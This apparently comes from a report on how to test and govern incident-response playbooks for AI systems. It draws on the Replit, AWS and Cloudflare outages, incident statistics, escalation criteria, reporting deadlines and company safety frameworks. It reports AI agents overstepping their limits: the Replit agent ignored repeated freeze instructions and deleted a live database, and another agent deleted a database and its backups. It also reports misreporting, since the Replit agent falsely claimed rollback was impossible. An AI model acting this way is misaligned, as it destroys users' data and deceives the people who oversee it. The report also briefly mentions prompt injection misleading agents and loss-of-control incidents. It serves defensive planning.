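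The most detailed account of the Replit incident comes from the customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was building an app with Replit's agent in July 2025 and told it eleven times in capital letters to stop changing code. The agent kept making changes and deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The app used one database for both development and live data, so the agent could reach the live records while working on a draft.

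The agent then gave Lemkin the false answer that rollback was impossible and every version of the database was gone, but he found that rollback worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) dates his post about this to 19 July, while LatestLY shows it dated 18 July, the same day as his post about the deletion. The recovery therefore seems to have come within about a day. The AI-generated text in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", which the recovery contradicts.

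Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Fortune (2025) adds that Replit was working on a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without it changing anything.

A tabletop exercise could have helped with the recovery. A facilitator who asked Lemkin how he would get his data back, and how he knew, would have found that he was relying on the agent for the answer. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation from the time, which said a rollback included "any database changes", so the right answer was available.

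Discussion would have helped less with the shared database, because SaaStr's team had never imagined that the development and live databases were the same and would have confidently given the wrong answer. The team could have tested this in minutes by adding a dummy record to the development version and checking whether it appeared in the live app. They could have tested the freeze just as easily, by asking the agent for a harmless change and checking whether the platform blocked it. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing enforced it.

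### Two outages in which the protective software failed

AWS rents computing power and data storage to other companies. Other systems find its database service, DynamoDB, by looking up the address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and numeric addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that keeps DynamoDB's entry current. One program, the Planner, writes plans that specify which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so updates can continue if one copy fails.

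On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it didn't check again. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor then deleted while it was in use. This emptied the directory entry and left the system in a state where none of the Enactors could apply another plan. The three copies therefore gave no protection, and people had to repair the system by hand.

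| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | The entry becomes empty and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 AM, 20 October | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers, which spread traffic across machines |
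| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for the load balancers |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch it on again |
| 2:20 PM | The disruption ends |

Restoring the DNS entry didn't end the outage. The system that manages physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out before finishing. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, and engineers tried several measures before restarts worked.

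The load balancers' automatic failover is the closest parallel to an AI playbook acting on a false alarm. New machines entered service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks even though they were otherwise sound. The failed checks triggered the failover, which removed working capacity and left some customers' applications without enough. Connections recovered when engineers turned the failover off.

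People in a tabletop would probably not have thought of the race between the Enactors. A system test would have missed it too, unless testers deliberately slowed one Enactor while the others ran on time. A tabletop could more easily have exposed the missing recovery procedure, if someone had asked what engineers would do if the server manager lost contact with thousands of machines. AWS is now building tests of that recovery. It has also disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it fixes the race, and is limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

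Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were making a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off using a "killswitch" for disabling faulty rules. The first change went out gradually, but the killswitch used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

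The second change began to spread at 08:47 UTC and had reached Cloudflare's whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal at 09:12. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

The killswitch did skip the rule, but this was an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules. Later code failed when it tried to read results that the skipped rule had never produced, and visitors got error pages. Staff had followed the standard procedure. Cloudflare had used the killswitch successfully several times, but never on an "execute" rule, and the bug had gone unnoticed for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) lists the episode under "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

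Cloudflare would probably have passed a tabletop exercise on this scenario, since its staff knew the right procedure and used it. A system test that switched off one rule of each type would have found the bug, but only if it ran on the older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software. The newer version, which Cloudflare was already running for some customers, didn't have the error, so testing only that version wouldn't have prevented the outage.

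The timeline also supports more automation. Detection took three minutes and the reversal spread in about one, but 21 minutes passed in between. If software had reversed the change as soon as the alerts fired, the outage might have lasted about five minutes. Cloudflare had planned safeguards of this kind after a similar outage on 18 November but hadn't finished deploying them. Two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare (2025) prioritised the work above everything else under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small".

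### How often organisations report a technical response

Four cases are too few to show how common containment and rollback are after AI incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,705 entries from three public collections: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. One news article represents each entry. A language model listed the actions that each article reported after the incident, then gave the entry up to five labels from a set of 32. This produced 6,893 classified entries. Most of the others were excluded because the model found no reported response.

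The 32 labels fall into eight categories: governance, technical and security controls, operational processes, transparency, corrective restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. Corrective restrictions, which include disabling a feature, withdrawing a service and rolling back a release, appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the collection. Legal and regulatory action was more common, at 33.5% to 44.6%. The label "Incident Response & Recovery", under operational processes, covers containing harm and restoring service. It appeared in about 31% of the classified entries from the AI Incident Database and 28% of those from AIAAIC. An entry can have both this label and a corrective restriction label, so their shares can't be added together.

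Restrictions appear in roughly 14% to 18% of all entries, including those without a reported response. The true share is probably higher, because companies often fix models without telling journalists. However, the labels cover announced plans as well as completed actions.

The labelling is also rough. Two people who independently labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81. One entry on ChatGPT's false statements about a Norwegian man was labelled as a restriction because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different tool. Two entries about the news site CNET did not get that label, although its owner had paused AI-written articles.

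Popchanovska and colleagues don't separate automatic responses from manual ones, and they say they didn't measure whether any response worked. Their figures suggest that organisations often restrict or repair AI systems after an incident, so the ability to do so is worth testing. But an assessor can't use these figures to decide how much to trust an automated playbook.

### When to act on an alarm that is probably false

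The AWS failover acted on false alarms. Any playbook for an AI agent will sometimes do the same, and when attacks are rare, most of the alarms it acts on may be false.

In a hypothetical example, one in 1,000 of a busy support agent's sessions is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious sessions but also raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 sessions, the detector catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are correct.

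Acting on such an alarm immediately can still make sense. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, C the loss from acting needlessly, and H the harm that the company averts by not waiting for a person. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C from acting at once and p × H from waiting. Acting at once has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C/(C + H).

| | Quarantine one session | Stop the whole service |
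|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting needlessly (C) | $200 | $500,000 |
| Harm averted by not waiting (H) | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Lowest probability that justifies acting | About 1% | About 33% |
| Expected cost of acting at once, per alarm | $183 | About $457,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting, per alarm | $1,737 | About $87,000 |
| Better choice at 9% | Quarantine immediately | Ask a person first |

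The same alarm therefore justifies one automatic action but not the other. An organisation that makes a single judgement about whether its detector is accurate enough for automation will be wrong about one of them.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only one session in 10,000 is malicious, about 0.94% of the same detector's alerts are correct, just below the 0.99% needed to justify quarantine. A playbook that saved money during a wave of attacks could lose money after the wave ends, even if its code didn't change. The company would have to keep estimating the rate of attacks, which is difficult when they are rare.

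The harm from waiting, H, depends on how long the wait lasts. It may be small if an engineer answers within five minutes, but could be much larger if nobody will look until morning. With the alarm in the example, stopping the whole service without asking would be worthwhile only if waiting did more than about $5.3 million of damage.

A second signal can help more than a slightly better detector. Suppose another check also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly confirms only 1% of the false alarms. About 90% of the alarms that pass both checks would then be real attacks, well above the threshold for stopping the service. This assumes the checks make unrelated mistakes. Two models that look for suspicious wording in the same ticket probably share many mistakes, but a count of changed accounts would be more independent.

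The calculation also treats each alarm separately. If a faulty update made the detector flag every session, the playbook would quarantine them all, at a cost of $200 each, and shut down the service. With a limit on automatic quarantines per hour, much like AWS's new limit on load balancers, the playbook would page somebody before that happened.

### What rollback leaves behind

OpenAI's rollback changed only the answers ChatGPT gave afterwards. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the older model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice that weekend. Similarly, a rollback does not undo payments, the support agent's emails or anything else that has left the company's systems.

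Even within those systems, a rollback may not return every part to the same point in time. Replit now warns in its documentation that restoring a live database doesn't change the app's code, and that rolling back code doesn't change live data. To return both to the same moment, a customer has to restore each one and republish the app. If they restore only the code, an old version of the app may run on data it can't process.

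Restoring data can also destroy good changes. Replit's point-in-time recovery replaces the live data with the data as it was at a chosen second. For the support agent, going back to 02:09 would correct the 40 email addresses but erase every legitimate change customers had made since. Staff would do better to correct the 40 accounts individually from the logs. After a restore, Replit allows another restore to an earlier moment but not to a later one, so a mistake in the chosen time could be permanent. Staff can check the time first using Replit's read-only view of past data.

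Containment may make recovery harder. Replit warns that if someone has changed the database credentials, data from before the change may not be viewable, even within the recovery period. A playbook that replaces those credentials at the start of an incident could therefore prevent engineers from viewing the last good data. Rolling back a development version on Replit also returns the agent's memory to its earlier state, which is another reason to save evidence first.

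Finally, the backup needed for rollback may be gone. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), a founder who posts on X as lifeof_jer reported that a coding agent had deleted his company's live database and all its volume-level backups with one command, in nine seconds. He gives only his side and wrote in anger at two suppliers, so his account is weak evidence about who was at fault. But a company can easily check whether its own agent's credentials would allow the same deletion.

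### The tests a playbook needs

A playbook that lists the right steps in the right order can still fail in all the ways described above. To find out whether it works, its owner needs to run it in stages, check what it restores, deliberately break things around it, and repeat the tests after changes.

**Staged runs** start on a copy of the system. The playbook then runs on live traffic, recording the actions it would have taken without taking them. This is the easiest way to measure false alarms. If the false alarm rate were 1%, 10,000 honest sessions would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. The same sessions would contain too few real attacks to measure detection, so the company has to plant its own. After that, the playbook can act on a small share of live sessions before it acts on all of them.

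Gradual release conflicts somewhat with fast containment, since a killswitch that takes an hour to spread is of little use. For an AI agent, the company can often avoid the problem by quarantining the suspicious session first, so that a bug in the quarantine code breaks one conversation instead of the whole service. Wider actions need an automatic health check that reverses them if errors rise.

In a restore check, the company should confirm that a backup exists, load it into a separate copy, compare a sample of records with the logs, and note how old the newest record is. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends validating a model's performance, safety and compliance before putting it back into service, and the support agent's playbook already includes such checks. Someone should also try to delete the backups on a copy, using the agent's own credentials, and the attempt should fail.

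**Failure injection** means breaking part of the system on purpose during a trial to see how the rest copes. The AWS outage suggests several faults to try:

- *A late component.* The log that supplies the count of changed accounts arrives two minutes behind, as the slow Enactor did, so the playbook acts on old information.
- *A wrong answer instead of no answer.* AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the site blocked legitimate customers from their support cases for almost three hours.
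- *A missing control panel.* For about an hour and a half, some AWS customers couldn't sign in to the panel they use to manage their systems. An engineer who planned to withdraw a tool by hand through that panel might have been locked out too.
- *A crowd.* Hundreds of sessions trigger the playbook together, and the work of quarantining them overloads the system that has to do it.

The missing control panel matters for the crediting rule proposed earlier. If one outage can disable both the script and the manual method, a trial that disables only the script will overstate the manual method's reliability.

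Retesting has to cover changes to whatever the playbook acts on, as well as changes to the playbook. Cloudflare's off switch was familiar, but the engineers had never used it on that type of rule. A simple precaution is to list everything the off switch can disable, with the software version and date of the last successful trial for each item. A blank date next to "execute" would have shown the engineers that they were about to disable that type of rule for the first time, and across the whole network.

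A supplier's changes can also make a recovery plan out of date. In July 2025, Lemkin's rollback restored his live data. Replit has since separated the development and live databases, and its documentation says that rolling back to a checkpoint, a saved state of a project, never changes the live database. A customer whose recovery plan from that summer says "roll back to the last checkpoint" would now recover the code and development data, but not the deleted live records.

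## Which decisions may be left to software?

Even a playbook that passes all these tests only carries out a decision somebody has already made. For the support agent, that decision was fairly small because it meant a few hours without two tools. A large AI developer may have to decide whether to take offline a model that millions of people use, report an incident to a regulator, or warn the public. People who agree that software should withdraw a tool in two seconds may still disagree about how much of these larger decisions software should handle.

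### Sending an alert and deciding what it means

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, describe a case from Canada in which detection seems to have worked. OpenAI's internal systems flagged violent conversations with a ChatGPT user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. If that account is right, better detection would not have helped. The company still had to judge whether the conversations were a credible threat, and to accept the consequences of being wrong in either direction. A rule that forwarded every flagged conversation to the police would have avoided this failure, but it would also have sent them conversations from many people who were writing fiction or venting.

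Software can easily send the alert. Judging severity is harder because it depends on facts outside the system, such as who relies on it and what they would do without it. Only a person or an organisation can accept the consequences. A company that used the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of roles could give the engineer's task of taking the model offline to a script and leave the incident commander accountable for it. If the script then takes the model offline by mistake, whoever approved the script will still have to explain this to customers.

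Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute would give software a larger role. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a future system with an "AI as an Incident Judge". This AI would work out the likely cause of abnormal behaviour from records of the system's components, then choose the smallest containment that would deal with it, such as stopping one function of an agent. The aim is to avoid having to shut down a whole system when nobody can tell which part has failed. Executives would set up and fund the arrangement. The appendix "Confirmation Flow for CAIO" (chief AI officer) is a reading guide, not an approval procedure. Its five questions check whether an executive understands the need for monitoring, control and funding, and direct anyone who answers "no" to the relevant chapter.

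This design is sensible for choosing which tool to withdraw, since a wrong choice is usually easy to reverse. Two weaknesses make it harder to assure. The judge would learn from each incident, so last month's trials might not show how it would choose today. It might also have to read the malicious ticket to understand what happened, and could be misled by the same instructions as the support agent. The AI Safety Institute has the automatic process run from detection to recovery, which leaves people to decide whether to tell a regulator or the public.

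### Written criteria for escalation

Software could apply more of people's judgement if they could write it down as rules. Gomez and colleagues, working through a research programme called the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tried to write such rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order to determine whether to escalate the incident, alert other countries, or take no international action.

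| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If clearly not, no action |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | The proposal excludes no field |
| 3 | Has an immediate trigger occurred? | If so, escalate |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess their combined harm |
| 5 | Is the harm in a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
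| 6 | Does the incident's spread require countries to coordinate? | Escalate or alert, depending on the spread |
| 7 | Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Was there a serious near miss that could recur in other systems? | If so, alert |

The first of three immediate triggers is that an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have been stolen and nobody has confirmed containment. The third is that a developer can't confirm that it can intervene in its system, correct it or shut it down.

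None of these triggers requires confirmed harm, because a developer can see that someone has copied its model but not what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea from public health, where countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization without first assessing how serious it is. The third trigger also makes playbook trials useful outside the company. A developer that tested its off switch last week can answer the question in minutes, but one that has never tested it may first have to find out whether it works.

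The threshold for criterion 5 is level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale. This falls between the European Union's AI Act, which mostly refers to "serious" harm without giving numbers, and California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For criterion 4, the assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for similar uses or affected groups, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. A single company can reliably check only for shared technical causes, because the other checks require data from its competitors.

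Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variations of each, for example with a different number of countries affected. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent.

Harm that accumulated slowly was harder to assess. At the peak of one incident, users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image met the severity threshold, so the case escalated only because the assessors added up the harm from all of them. An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, led to an alert because security researchers had reached about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, although little harm followed. The Canadian case led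 to no action, because AI might have given warning of the shooting but did not cause it.

These tests show that people can apply the criteria, but they are weak evidence that the criteria give the right answers. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They also dropped a case about military targeting as out of scope, although their own criterion 2 excludes no field.

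The support-agent incident shows another problem. Forty wrong email addresses and some leaked order histories are far from "severe", so the incident passes criterion 5 without escalating. But the first question under criterion 6 is whether confirmed harm has occurred in two or more jurisdictions, and a "yes" leads straight to escalation. If one of the 40 customers lives in France and another in Germany, software that followed the flowchart would escalate the incident as an international one. A person would notice that this defeats the purpose of the criterion, which is to find incidents that countries need to handle together.

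Adding a minimum level of harm to criterion 6 would fix this fault, but there are probably others. For now, software should supply facts for the criteria and a person should choose the outcome. Software can count the countries affected, match model versions and list recent incidents. It is much less able to decide whether a chatbot's chemistry advice was "expert-level". People also find it difficult to apply thresholds based on legal terms. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, give the example of an infringement of European fundamental-rights obligations, which is hard to test for during an emergency. They recommend using tabletop walkthroughs to find such terms and agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident.

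The proposal partly fills a gap that the research organisation RAND identified a year earlier. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The third immediate trigger is one possible threshold. A government would know from it when to call other governments, but not which emergency measures any of them should take.

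### Deadlines for telling a regulator

The decision to report an incident has to meet legal deadlines. California's SB 53 sets them for developers of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act will do so once it takes effect. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives specific deadlines.

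| Rules | Event | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident covered by the law | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
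| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the time the lawyers spend arguing about whether an event qualifies leaves less time to report it.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the reporting deadlines. Gomez and colleagues point out that the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that knew its model had been stolen would not have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt, while a developer that had signed the European Code would have five days to report it. The only event on California's list that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially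 greater catastrophic risk.

None of these rules covers the subscription company, which only uses a model. Its deadlines come from privacy law. If any of the 40 customers live in the European Union, the company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the data protection authority. Without an alert, it became aware at 08:40, when the customer phoned. An alert might start the 72 hours soon after 02:12, so the company needs somebody to read it.

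Software can do most of the clerical work for all three of the big decisions, but each needs a named person and a deputy:

| Decision | What software can prepare | What the named person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Take a widely used model offline | A list of dependent services, the alarm's past accuracy, and a tested fallback | Whether stopping would do less harm than continuing |
| Tell a regulator | The deadline, a timeline of events, and a draft with the known facts | Whether the event meets the legal definition, and what to state about its cause |
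| Warn the public | A list of affected people and a draft message | Whether a warning would help people protect themselves or help attackers repeat the incident |

If a reporting deadline is approaching and nobody has decided whether to file, software should keep calling people. It shouldn't file the report itself unless the lawyer has approved automatic filing for that kind of event. A regulator can accept a correction, but the organization may already have admitted, in an automatic report, to a cause that turns out to be wrong.

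### What AI companies have promised

A published safety framework would be the natural place for an AI developer to name these people. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve such frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

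Many of the frameworks were vague about the decisions at issue here. Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Plans for dealing with loss of control mostly described research still to be done. The scores are for written promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documents may not reflect what companies do. A company with a low score may have an excellent off switch and a well-rehearsed rota, but an outsider can't tell that from its framework.

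Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so the 34% applies to a document that is no longer in force. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a commitment to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, does not include that commitment or any promise to hold incident exercises. The company may still be preparing for incidents, and it handles legal requirements, including those of SB 53, in separate documents. But an assessor can no longer use the main policy as evidence of a promise to prepare.

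Under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether the risk assessment for a planned release is adequate and whether deployment may go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it. These procedures suit decisions that people can prepare for over several weeks, but the policy doesn't name anyone to take a model offline in an overnight emergency.

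Anthropic has also given up a decision it had made in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause development, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Anthropic still promises to delay in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

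The company says it made the change because if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That argument applies to pauses lasting months. It is a weak reason to stop an engineer from taking a malfunctioning model offline for an afternoon, since competitors gain little from a few hours.

Other companies' frameworks have grown too, but it is still uncertain who has the authority to decide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

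### Automatic shutdown and its dangers

Some failures happen too fast for any named person to stop, even one with clear authority to act. In the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, one large sell order set off a chain reaction among trading programs. Gomez and colleagues recount that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within 15 minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. If networks of AI agents can fail in a similar way, a shutdown that requires a meeting first will come too late.

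Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the severity of an incident should determine how drastic the response may be. For accidents, such as agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. If an AI system is actively working against human control, he wants people to authorise each step, with more senior approval for more drastic ones. He considers automation mostly unsuited to the gravest measures because a false alarm would do so much damage. He allows a possible exception, with an extremely high threshold, for cases where people have lost the ability to act.

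The comparison with stock markets supports brief, easily reversed stops. Traders can wait out a halt, but a hospital or bank that has built a service on an AI model may have no substitute ready. Restarting can also set off new failures, as it did in the AWS outage. A developer that shuts down a popular model may cause failures in systems it has never seen. These risks raise the threshold for stopping a whole service automatically.

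Attackers who learn what triggers a shutdown can also cause one on purpose. The support agent's playbook is vulnerable to this because it withdraws both tools from the whole agent. Anyone who can get the agent to make three changes from one ticket can stop it from replying to any other customer, and an extortionist could do this every morning without stealing anything.

The company could reduce the danger by giving each session its own credentials. If the software saw evidence that an attacker can easily produce, such as a malicious ticket, it would then cut off only the attacker's session. It would withdraw tools from everyone only if it had evidence that is harder to fake, such as a failed attempt to cancel the session's credentials, or a person's approval. Human approval helps only if people have time to think, because an attacker can set off so many alarms that the engineer starts approving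 them without reading.

### Authority granted in advance

The choice between a fast machine and a slow person is less stark if the person decides before the incident. If a cancelled credential still works, the support agent's playbook can only page the head of support, who may be asleep. She could instead sign a rule like this:

> If a cancelled credential still works and I have not answered within two minutes, the playbook takes the agent offline for up to four hours. After that, my deputy or I must decide whether to extend the shutdown. I review every use of this rule on the next working day.

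At the rate in the invented case, a two-minute wait would affect about four more accounts, and she may decide that this is too many. The rule still leaves the judgement with her, but she makes it before an incident, when she has time to ask what a four-hour shutdown would do to customers. The time limit matters because someone has to take responsibility again before a short emergency measure becomes a long outage.

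The same approach works for escalation. The privacy lawyer can decide in advance which facts require a report and give her deputy written authority to send it. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, similarly argues that governments can act faster in an AI emergency if they have response options ready.

A system test can confirm that the playbook takes the agent offline after two minutes without an answer, but not whether the head of support would still want it to once she saw the result. That question is a good one for a tabletop exercise because it concerns what people are prepared to accept. Somani and colleagues also want AI developers to have well-defined escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises on them.

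The facilitator should choose cases where the rules might give the wrong result. In one, a business customer legitimately asks the agent to move 200 employees to a new email domain, but the third change sets off the alert, and the playbook withdraws both tools on the busiest morning of the year. In another, an attacker uses each of 30 tickets to change only two accounts, so the alert never goes off. In a third, the shutdown rule has taken the agent offline three nights in a row, each time because of a fault in the credential check.

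The head of support might decide that large requests from business customers should go to staff before the agent sees them. She might also want a second alert that counts changes across all tickets, and a limit on how often the playbook may shut the agent down without her. The engineer then has to build and test these changes. If the company later lets the agent issue refunds, it should ask her to sign the rule again, because a missed attack or a needless shutdown could then do much more harm than when she first signed.
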